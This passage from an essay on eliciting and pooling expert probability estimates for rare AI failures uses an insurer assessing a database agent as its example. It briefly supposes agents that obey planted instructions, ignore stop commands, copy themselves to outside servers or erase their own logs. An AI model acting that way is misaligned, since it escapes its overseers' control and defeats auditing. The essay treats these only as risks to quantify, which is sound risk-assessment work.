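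The bias is real, but the example is close to a worst case, because the experts are exactly tied and any toss puts one ahead. If one expert were far better than the other, removing one seed would matter much less. But Cooke also shows large swings in real data. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, an expert's weight could range from 0.41 to 1 depending on which of the 23 seeds was removed.

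Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's scores. His supplement compares them with the published ones, and many do not match. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng report a product of 0.000006 for performance weighting, while the published figure is 0.25. Cooke could not identify six of their 28 studies. He acknowledges that some published scores came from old software, and that Lin and Cheng may have dropped questions that few experts answered. Still, discrepancies this large are a good reason to give their null result little weight.

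Colson and Cooke's own test is also open to criticism, because its result depends on how many seeds the analyst holds out. In 2013, Cooke recommended using fewer than half of the seeds to set the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. Four years later, Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80% of the seeds, which leaves only two for the test in a typical study with ten. They had a sensible reason, which is that weights based on a few seeds are unstable and differ greatly from those the study would really use. But when they set the weights from 30% or 40% of the seeds, performance weighting won in only 20 of the 33 studies, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 0.15. The average ratio still favoured performance weighting at every split they tried. Performance weighting therefore probably has an advantage on questions like the seeds, though it is smaller and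 less certain than "26 of 33" suggests.

### Does skill on the seeds carry over to rare failures?

The second premise was that someone can check the experts' skill and that this skill carries over to the target question. The Classical Model largely meets the first part, because it produces a score that an outsider can recompute. By this score, most experts are overconfident.

There is much less evidence for the second half. In nearly all these tests, the analyst predicts some seeds from other seeds, which the same people answered in the same session and the same format. According to Cooke, analysts later observed the answers to the target questions in only a few studies. This is to be expected, since panels are convened for questions whose answers are hard to observe. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the experts' differences came from something particular to the seeds, the results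 might not extend to the targets. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) also reports that in 6,761 forecasts with known answers, differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between experts. A good score may therefore depend heavily on which questions the analyst picked.

Skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging whether quantities move together. This matters for the database agent because the estimate of its failure probability depends heavily on whether its three safeguards fail independently. An expert who is good at estimating how often each safeguard fails may be no better than the rest of the panel at judging how often they fail together.

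Probabilities near zero raise a further difficulty, which is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an expert gives each of 300 independent yes-or-no seeds a probability of 1 in 1,000, and none of the events happens. If she is right, this result had a 74% chance:

$$0.999^{300}\approx 0.74 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

Suppose an expert gives each of 300 independent seed events a probability of 1 in 1,000, and none of them occurs. If the true probability of each event is 1 in 100, there was still a 5% chance of that result. So 300 seed questions are barely enough to expose an error by a factor of ten, and no panel will answer that many. With ten questions, the chance of seeing no event is 99% if the expert is right and 90% if the events are ten times as likely as she thinks.

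Changing the scoring rule does not help. A common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 1 in 100, an expert who says so can expect a penalty of 0.00990 per question, and one who says 1 in 1,000 can expect 0.00998. The difference is less than 1%, and random variation in the outcomes would hide it. Cooke proposed a version of the Classical Model for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane report that it needs many more seeds and that hardly anyone has used it.

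Analysts can partly avoid this problem by asking about rates instead of events. The hosting company's logs might show that 37 of every million backup jobs fail without raising an alarm. An expert can give quantiles for that rate, and one such seed draws on a million trials. Ten such seeds would show whether she can judge rates of a few per hundred thousand, which are much closer to the target question than ordinary percentages are. Hanea and Nane advise asking the seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, so the insurer should ask about deletions as a rate too.

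This works only for failures that have happened often enough to count. Hemming and colleagues had this problem in their reef study, where the true answers to two questions were zero. The model requires three different quantiles above zero, so they had changed the experts' zeros to tiny positive numbers, which left the true value below everyone's range. When they raised the true values slightly to fit, the median statistical accuracy of most of the averages rose from around 0.36 to above 0.53. They advise against using counts that are often zero as seeds, and the count for a failure mode with no recorded case is always zero.

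The extremes of the experts' ranges also get very little testing. With ten seeds, an average of only 0.5 true values should fall above a perfectly calibrated expert's 95% quantiles. No seed tests how she would have divided the last 5%, which the model spreads evenly up to the end of the span. Yet the insurer's 17% came largely from the top of the range. Premise 2 therefore holds for quantities that the company can measure, but it remains an assumption for failures that nobody has seen. Bad scores are more useful than good ones here, because there is no obvious reason to trust an expert on rare failures if she can't give well-calibrated ranges for common ones, while a good score mostly shows that she has avoided one kind of error.

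### What could serve as seeds for AI failures

None of the 33 studies that Cooke lists is about AI systems. The most similar are probably two Dutch studies of human error, one about air traffic controllers and one about flight crews. They offer little guidance because their results differ. On held-out seeds, performance weighting did about as well as equal weighting in the study of controllers and more than seven times as well in the study of crews. Each study had only five experts.

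Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best are predictions in the same field as the target question, with answers that arrive soon after the elicitation. Past facts from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring field are acceptable. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

| Source of seeds | Example | What makes it go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | Percentage of next month's test tasks in which the agent opens the wrong database | The company publishes the results or replaces the model |
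| Red-team success rates (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses) | Percentage of 500 planted instructions that the agent obeys | The company adds defences, or attackers find better methods |
| Incident counts | Number of customers who ask for lost data back next quarter | The customers, the agent's permissions or the reporting rules change |

Seed questions should be easier to find for AI failures than they were for the reef. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions that could be settled by monitoring within three to six months, even though the reef is among the better-monitored ecosystems. The database agent completes about 2,700 tasks a day, so a prediction about its errors could be checked within a week. Incident counts take longer, but New York's yearly figures on critical safety incidents, due from 2028, could provide a few good seed questions if experts predict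 them before publication.

Each source of seed questions has a weakness. Evaluation results show what the agent does in tests, which may differ from what it does for customers. A red team's success rate depends on the team as much as on the agent, so the question has to specify the set of attacks, or the experts will be estimating different things. Incident counts include only the incidents people report, and for the worst failures they will mostly be zero.

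Access to data is another obstacle. The developer's staff are best placed to write the seed questions because they hold the logs, but they also know the answers, so nobody can score them on past results from their own system. They could be scored on predictions instead, provided they cannot see the data in advance or influence the outcome. Outside experts might find the answers, and Hemming and colleagues warn that participants in an elicitation by email may come across the source of a seed question while researching it. For questions about past facts, Hanea and Nane advise having each expert answer with the facilitator present, if only by video.

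Seeds about AI systems probably go out of date faster than seeds about volcanoes or carp. If the hosting company installs a new model in March, results from January describe a system that no longer runs, and a question about them becomes one about a past fact from a neighbouring field, the kind of seed Hanea and Nane rank last. How much this matters depends on what the seeds measure. An expert's knowledge of how often the old model confused two databases may be useless by April, but her habit of giving wide enough ranges could last for years. The Classical Model combines the two in one score, and neither Hanea and Nane nor Hemming and colleagues know how much a seed can differ from the target question before the score stops being informative. The insurer could learn something about this by scoring the same panel on fresh seeds after the new model arrives and checking whether the ranking of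 experts stays the same.

On a mixed panel, ten seeds about backups would favour the administrators, and ten about planted instructions would favour the security testers. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set, or separate panels with their own seeds if the budget allows. They also suggest at least 15 seeds for a workshop of a day or more, rather than the traditional eight to ten. They want analysts to publish every question and each seed's type, so that a reader could see, for instance, that an expert earned most of the weight in the estimate of next month's data loss by correctly predicting how often the agent asks for confirmation.

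## Combining the experts' answers

An analyst who has scored a panel on seed questions knows how much weight to give each expert, but still has to choose a formula for combining their answers. The choice often matters little for common events. If one expert says 30% and another says 80%, the arithmetic average of the probabilities is 55%, and the geometric average of the odds corresponds to a probability of 57%. For rare events, the two averages can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

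### The main rules

Suppose $n$ experts give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for the same event. The arithmetic average, also called the linear pool, is

$$p_{\text{arith}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

The geometric average, or logarithmic pool, uses odds, which are $p/(1-p)$. The analyst averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{geo}}}{1-p_{\text{geo}}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

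For small probabilities, this is almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. An analyst can replace $1/n$ with unequal weights in both formulas. The Classical Model, for example, is an arithmetic average with performance weights.

The median is the middle answer. Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from one-half. With $\gamma=2$, an average of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in a million.

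If the experts give ranges for a quantity, such as deletions per year, the analyst can also average their quantiles, with separate averages for the 5% quantiles, the medians and the 95% quantiles. The linear pool instead averages the experts' probabilities that the true value lies below each possible figure.

### Five experts who disagree

Suppose five experts put the chance that the database agent destroys a customer's data this year at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That loss would cost the insurer $10 million.

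| Rule | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 2.0% | $202,000 |
| Geometric average | 0.016% | $1,600 |
| Median | 0.01% | $1,000 |
| Geometric average, extremized with $\gamma=2$ | 0.0000026% | 26 cents |

The expert who said 1 in 10 accounts for 99% of the arithmetic average. Without her, it would be 0.028%.

The case for the arithmetic average is that the alarmed expert may know something the others don't, perhaps because she has seen another company's agent fail in the same way. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that an arithmetic average is exactly right when each answer describes a different case, only one case is true, and each answer's weight is the probability of its case. So if the insurer thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one who has understood the agent, it should put the probability of failure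 at 2%. Even if it gives the alarmed expert only a 1% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the others, it should put the probability at 0.13%, eight times the geometric average.

The case for the other rules is that she may have made a mistake. One participant in the reef study wrote 60 and later corrected it to 0.6. If she made the same kind of slip and meant 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10, the arithmetic average is about 48 times too high and the geometric average is 2.5 times too high, while the median is unaffected. The geometric average offers much less protection against a carelessly low answer. If the most optimistic expert had said 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a million, it would be 16 times lower, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

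The panel has not settled the question, so the insurer should have the analyst ask the alarmed expert for her reasons. If she misread the question, she can correct her answer. If she has good evidence, the other four should hear it and revise theirs. If they still disagree, the insurer should set the premium close to the arithmetic average, because its expected loss depends mostly on the chance that she is right.

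### What each rule keeps and breaks

For some rules, the result also depends on whether the analyst pools the experts' answers before or after adding up the failure modes. Suppose three experts agree that the total chance of a deletion is about 1%, but each worries about a different failure mode, giving it 1% and the other two 0.01% each. If the analyst pools the answers for each mode and then adds the results, the arithmetic average gives 1.02%, which matches each expert's total. The geometric average gives 0.14% and the median gives 0.03%, so analysts who use either rule this way could greatly understate a risk that the whole panel agrees on.

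*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes this property of the arithmetic average but does not present it as an advantage. In its example, two professors give probabilities for where Richard Nixon lives and whether he is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials may show that one professor's answers about residence deserve no weight, and an analyst who pools only the residence answers would miss this. This is a good reason to read all of an expert's answers, but hardly a reason to prefer a rule under which the pooled probabilities of the parts do not sum to the pooled probability of the whole.

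Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, surveys two standard objections to the arithmetic average that do not apply to the geometric average. The first is that the arithmetic average does not preserve independence. Suppose one expert thinks that each of the agent's three safeguards lets through 1 bad command in 10, another thinks each lets through 1 in 1,000, and both think the safeguards fail independently. If the analyst averages the answers for each safeguard and then multiplies, the chance that all three fail is 0.013%. If the analyst multiplies each expert's figures first and then averages, it is 0.05%. The geometric average gives about one in a million in either order. An analyst who uses the arithmetic average should multiply first, because if one of the two experts is right, that expert is right about all three safeguards.

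The other objection to averaging the probabilities is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after the update on new evidence. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a deletion at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, and then the agent has a near miss that both consider ten times as likely if a deletion is coming as if one is not. Averaging first gives 35%, while updating first gives 27%. Taking the geometric average of the odds gives a probability of 9.5% in either order.

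*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that this consistency is not an appealing requirement when experts start from different beliefs. In the example, the pessimist thought a near miss more likely than the optimist did, so when one happens, the pessimist should get more weight. Averaging first and then updating raises the pessimist's weight from 50% to 65%, while the geometric average leaves both weights unchanged.

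Extremizing breaks a more basic property: when all the experts give the same probability, the combined probability should equal it. If all five experts say 1%, extremizing with $\gamma=2$ gives 0.01%. That can be correct only if the experts have separate evidence.

### Averaging quantiles

Averaging quantiles is easy, since the analyst needs only three numbers from each expert and doesn't have to fit any curves. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that the averaged range is only as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, however far apart they are. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The linear pool spreads the probability between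 0 and 11.

Averaging the experts' quantiles does badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke report that the hypothesis of statistical accuracy was rejected for the averaged quantiles at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. In the larger set of 49 studies, Cooke found that it was rejected at that level in 28, and in 15 of those at the 0.1% level. For the equal-weight linear pool, it was rejected at the 5% level in only two. In a study of oil prices and emissions, with the same six experts and the same seeds, the linear pool scored 0.88 for statistical accuracy and the averaged quantiles scored 0.0000000002. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seeds was a good predictor of such failures, so an analyst without seeds would not have anticipated the one in the oil study.

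*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles, using forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaged quantiles have the same mean as the linear pool and always have a lower variance. This can be an advantage because the linear pool can be too spread out, as Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. Cooke's test is also lenient toward wide ranges like the linear pool's. But Cooke and colleagues found that the linear pool also gave better point estimates, with medians 29% closer to the truth than averaged medians.

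For rare failures, a narrow range can hide the most important disagreement. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0.001 to 0.01 deletions a year and another's is 1 to 10. Averaging the quantiles on a logarithmic scale gives 0.03 to 0.3, and a chance of about 12% that at least one deletion happens this year. The linear pool gives about 45%, because it keeps the even chance that the second expert is right. (Both figures assume bell curves on a logarithmic scale.)

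The linear pool preserves a warning even from an expert with little weight. In a fictional example from TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles*, one expert thinks a dike has a 2% to 10% chance of failing in severe conditions, and another thinks the chance is 75% to 90%. When the second expert gets only 10% of the weight, the pooled median is 6%, but the 95% quantile is 86%.

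Averaging quantiles does make sense for interpolation. In Cooke's example, experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source. An analyst who needs the spread at 15 kilometres wants a distribution that lies between the ones for 10 and 20 kilometres, not a mixture of them.

### Extremizing and the starting point

The reason for extremizing is that several people with different evidence know more together than any one of them does. If five forecasters each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons could be much more confident than 60%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that each forecast also includes the belief the experts shared at the start, so an average gives that belief too much weight. If the experts' evidence is independent and their shared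 starting odds were $o_0$, the combined odds are

$$o=o_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

where $o_i$ are the odds that expert $i$ gives. When the starting probability is one-half, this is the same as extremizing the geometric average with $\gamma=n$.

A starting point of one-half makes no sense for a rare failure. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The usual method would push the forecast away from one-half, toward zero, but it should go up because the forecasters evidently have reasons to think rain is more likely than usual. Similarly, if experts normally put a failure at 1 in 10,000 and a worrying incident has led them to say 1 in 100, the usual method would cancel out their warning.

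The right starting point is also hard to choose, because nobody has measured the base rate of an unseen failure mode. If the five experts in the earlier example had independent evidence and all started from 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 1 in 900. If they all started from 1 in 1,000, it gives 1 in 9 million. The higher starting point leads to the lower result because most of the experts' answers are then below it and count as evidence against a deletion.

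Tests of extremizing have mostly been favourable, but the events were not rare, so the results don't show what extremizing does to a one-in-a-million estimate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) used forecasts from 44 superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in the previous year of a tournament. Of the 123 events, such as a French troop withdrawal from Mali, 23 happened. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.132 for the arithmetic average, 0.128 for the geometric average and 0.123 for an extremizing method. Satopää and colleagues also changed every forecast of 0 to 0.001, so the data included no forecasts below 1 in 1,000. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on loan defaults and defective used cars, with forecasts from algorithms instead of people, and found it more accurate than existing methods.

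How the methods compare also depends on the score used. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the arithmetic average, the geometric average and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of one-half, so counting correct yes-or-no predictions cannot distinguish between them. The Brier score can, but it gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0 and 1, while an insurer that refuses cover when the probability of failure is above 1 in 1,000 cares about a tiny part of that range.

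### Experts who have read the same papers

Extremizing also requires the experts to have separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly says that the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell which answer is right without knowing what the forecasters saw.

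The members of an AI panel have probably seen much the same evidence, because they read the same papers, know about the same few incidents and look at the same test results. Suppose five experts each start with a 1 in 100 estimate of the probability of failure, then lower it to 1 in 1,000 after reading that the database agent passed 10,000 tests. Five independent pieces of evidence that strong would justify an estimate of 1 in 10 million, but the experts all relied on the same one, so the right answer is still 1 in 1,000.

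Real panels fall somewhere in between. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, if each expert knows only a small part of what matters and shares a proportion $\lambda$ of it with each of the others, the right factor is roughly

$$\gamma=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\lambda}$$

The table applies this factor to the five experts' shift from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, measured in log odds.

| Evidence in common ($\lambda$) | Factor | Combined probability |
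|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1 in 4,700 |
| All | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

An analyst who assumes the experts are fully independent when they share 10% of their evidence will get an answer 27 times too low. In simulations with two sources, Tammet and colleagues found that the best factor was 2 for independent evidence, 1 for identical evidence and about 1.2 when each source had one shared and one private observation. In the last case, even the best factor left some error, because the correct adjustment varied between sets of observations.

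Wrongly assuming that sources are independent can also do more harm than wrongly assuming that they are not. The arithmetic average still achieved 79% of the best possible improvement over always answering 50%, measured by a logarithmic score, when the two sources were independent. But multiplying the odds, as if the reports were independent evidence, scored worse than always answering 50% when the reports described alternative cases.

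Discussion makes experts less independent because they share evidence. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, or of people who rate their own expertise highly, often needs little or no extremizing. An analyst should therefore not extremize the final answers of an IDEA panel, whose members have spent days exchanging reasons.

The analyst could instead ask the experts for more than a probability. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) explains that, in the worst case, combining any number of forecasts is only a constant factor better than picking one at random, but that asking additional questions can greatly improve the result. Even a list of the evidence each expert relied on would show whether, say, five low estimates all came from the same test report.

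### Does the pooling rule decide the answer?

Premise 3, that the pooling rule does not decide the answer, is clearly false for the five experts, because the arithmetic average of their estimates is about 200 times the median. If the insurer refuses cover when the pooled probability is above 1%, the choice of rule determines whether the hosting company gets a policy. But the premise can hold for a panel that agrees more closely. If three experts say 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, the arithmetic average is 0.12%, and the geometric average and the median are both 0.10%.

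Whether the choice of rule affects the decision is easy to check, unlike whether skill on seed questions carries over to rare failures. The analyst applies several rules and sees whether the decision changes. If it does, no single combined estimate is credible, although the individual answers may still be useful. For a rare and costly failure, the arithmetic average is the best default, because the main danger is ignoring a correct warning. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing any answers, so that nobody can pick one because it gives a convenient premium.

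A published estimate should include every expert's answer, without names, with the reasons and main evidence behind it. If the group agreed on one distribution, as in SHELF, the report should include the private estimates from before the discussion. It should also give the arithmetic average, the geometric average and the median, any weights the analyst used, and the arithmetic average with each expert left out in turn. An analyst who extremizes should also state the factor, the starting probability and the reason for believing the experts had separate evidence.

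## What form the answer should take

Publishing every expert's answer helps only if the experts answered the same question. Premise 1 was that the event is defined precisely enough for people to count it, but the usual terms for the worst AI failures aren't defined that precisely.

### Defining the event

Under California's Senate Bill 53, an event that kills just over 50 people can count as a catastrophe. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. An expert could give the first event a probability of 30% and the second 0.1% without contradicting herself. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, and its summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the experts' medians as 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for human extinction. The superforecasters'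 medians were 9% and 1%. Anyone who mistakes the catastrophe figure for the extinction figure, or the reverse, is therefore off by a factor of three to nine.

The term "loss of control" does not specify a threshold. One expert may picture an agent that ignores a stop command for a minute, another an agent that copies itself to an outside server, and a third a world in which nobody can shut AI systems down. If they answer 60%, 2% and 0.01%, the analyst cannot tell whether they disagree. No pooling rule helps, because the average of the three answers is not the probability of any event.

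Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions: he tied each one to an objective measure and set a deadline. The insurer can do the same. Suppose its first draft is "How likely is it that the agent will get out of control and do serious damage?" A version that people could count might read:

> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will the database agent, or any version that replaces it, run a command that leaves a customer's live data and every copy held by the hosting company unrecoverable for 72 hours, without the customer having asked for the deletion? The auditor named in the policy will decide by March 31, 2028, using the complete command logs.

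This wording specifies a system, a period, a threshold and a judge. It includes "any version that replaces it", so the experts should allow for the new model in March. A customer's private copy no longer matters, because only the hosting company's copies count. A deletion that an attacker tricked the agent into making counts, because the customer did not ask for it.

Before anyone estimates a probability, the panel should still look for cases the definition doesn't settle. The customer might get back 99% of the records, for example, so the analyst has to specify the minimum share that must be lost for the event to count. The auditor also needs a rule for missing evidence, in case the agent has erased its own logs.

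A precise question can also be the wrong one. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not consider whether it would go to mainframes or to laptops and game consoles. The insurer's question has a similar gap, because an agent that quietly corrupts every record without deleting any would not count.

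Asking about several levels of damage helps because smaller losses are common enough to observe and may provide some evidence about larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock whose thresholds run from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The insurer could ask about the loss of one file, the loss of a database with its backups intact, and the loss of a database and its backups.

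Questions about safeguards need particular care. Suppose the insurer asks for the probability of a deletion "if the company requires human approval for every deletion". An expert might reason that the company would only do this after some frightening near misses, and so give a higher probability than they would without the rule. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when deaths are high. They solve it by having forecasters assume that the measure takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same.

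Premise 1 therefore holds for the deletion, after an hour or two of arguing over the wording. It can hold for "loss of control" only after someone chooses a definition, and the estimate then applies only to that definition.

### Very small numbers

Even when experts agree on the event, their answers can depend on how the analyst asks for the number. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier polling in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common one was about 1%. Answers would be expected to cluster at 1% if many people treat it as the smallest answer that doesn't mean "impossible".

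Rounding of this kind can greatly distort a panel's average. Suppose everyone on a panel believes the probability is 1 in 10,000, but the form accepts only whole percentages. If half of them write 0 and half write 1, the average is 0.5%, which is 50 times what they all believe. Skilled forecasters also write zeros. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found that between 3% and 6% of the answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these came from superforecasters. The forecasters who wrote zero probably meant that the probability was too small to bother with.

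The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test of response format. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. These were the medians:

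| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside reference events |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers about AI fell by a factor of 600,000. If the insurer's panel reacted as strongly, the expected loss on a $10 million claim would fall from $200,000 to 33 cents.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples. Lightning and presidents may have been low anchors, just as "1 to 100" may be a high one. A reader who commented on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group percentages beside rare events and another group odds beside common events. The experiment also doesn't show which format is better, because nobody knows the right answer, but a test on rare events with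 known rates could.

Experts may be harder to sway than the public. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on the subject. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the answer by a factor of 600. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, written after the first questions had resolved, still lists better methods for low probabilities as future work.

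Some precautions take little effort in the meantime. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on the institute's plans, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down, and showing people what their answers imply. The analyst could tell an expert that her middle value of 0.05 deletions a year means one deletion every 20 years, and that her figure for hidden instructions alone is higher than her figure for all causes together. The analyst could also have half the panel answer in percentages and half in "1 in X", with reference events on both sides of the plausible range. If the two halves differ by a factor of a hundred, the insurer should know that before it looks at any average.

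### Rewarding honest answers

Experts may also report something other than what they believe, to protect an employer, to look sensible or to finish early. A proper scoring rule discourages this because an expert gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2025) surveys the methods economists use to reward people for reporting their beliefs truthfully.

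Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose the analyst fines each expert in proportion to the distance between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is 1% would pay the least, on average, by answering zero. If the fine is proportional to the squared distance, as in the Brier score, she would pay the least on average by answering 1%.

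The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability an expert gave to what actually happened, is also proper and is much more sensitive near zero. If the true chance is 1 in 100, an expert who says 1 in 1,000 can expect a penalty 25% larger than one who says 1 in 100. With the Brier score, the difference is less than 1%. An expert who answers zero and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, which no later score can offset. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the logarithmic score for this reason. But the extra penalty arises only in the one case in a hundred where the failure happens, and in the other 99 the overconfident expert scores slightly better. The score therefore gives experts a good reason to be careful but doesn't help the analyst check whether they were.

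Some people would penalize underestimates of catastrophic risks more than overestimates. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues instead that forecasts should be unbiased and that decision-makers should add caution afterward. For example, an insurer can add a margin to the premium instead of encouraging its experts to exaggerate.

All these rules require a known outcome. The insurer will know within 15 months whether its agent destroyed a customer's data, but nobody will ever learn what would have happened if the company had kept its backups offline. Nor can a forecaster be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, since nobody would be alive to receive the reward.

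#### Reciprocal scoring

To get around this, Karger and colleagues proposed that an organizer recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two groups, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully, she does best by reporting her own best estimate of the truth, since that is also her best guess at their median.

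Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also win without doing any research, though. Suppose three people forecast how many people will die in pandemics over the next century, and get a prize only if their answers match. They could win by doing serious research and all answering 500 million, or by all answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research regardless, and expects careful researchers to reach the same answer.

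The more serious weakness concerns experts who know something the others don't. In their model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize with weight $\pi$. Her best forecast is then

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

where $E[\theta]$ is her estimate of the true value and $E[\bar f]$ is what she expects the others to say on average. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased and that nobody has reason to expect the others to differ from her, so the two terms are equal and she reports her honest estimate. Now take the alarmed expert who has seen another company's agent fail. She believes 10% but expects the others to say 0.1%. With equal weights she would report about 5%, and if the prize mattered nine times as much as the truth, about 1%. The scheme would pay her to hide the very warning that the insurer needs.

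Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, while a team of five will miss it 59% of the time. AI panels are usually closer to five people than to 50.

An experiment in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third knew that nobody would score them. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors of the three groups' middle estimates were -0.53, -0.52 and -0.34. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against the truth, and clearly better than no incentive.

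On the full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, at -0.51 against -0.61. That result is hard to interpret because the measure added up the squared distance of every quantile from the truth. A forecaster minimizes that sum by giving every quantile the same value, so she gets a worse score for reporting her uncertainty honestly. We can learn very little from this test about rare failures, where most of the expected loss comes from the top of the range. All ten questions were also about ordinary quantities with plenty of public data.

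The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts. But people tend to assume that others share their opinions, so on a panel where most answers are low, those with low answers will predict the rest well whether or not they are right. Their success at predicting others therefore doesn't show that the lower estimates are better. Accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved doesn't show this either, because it had no detectable relation to views on long-run risk.

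#### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum turns the same tendency to advantage. Each person chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will choose each one. An answer $j$ then earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\bar y_j}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share who chose it and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. People earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than other people do, so she should expect her own honest answer to score well. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

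This treats people with minority views better than reciprocal scoring does. Suppose 30% of a large panel say the chance of a deletion is above 1 in 1,000, but panelists typically predicted that 15% would. Each person in that 30% scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while those in the majority lose a little.

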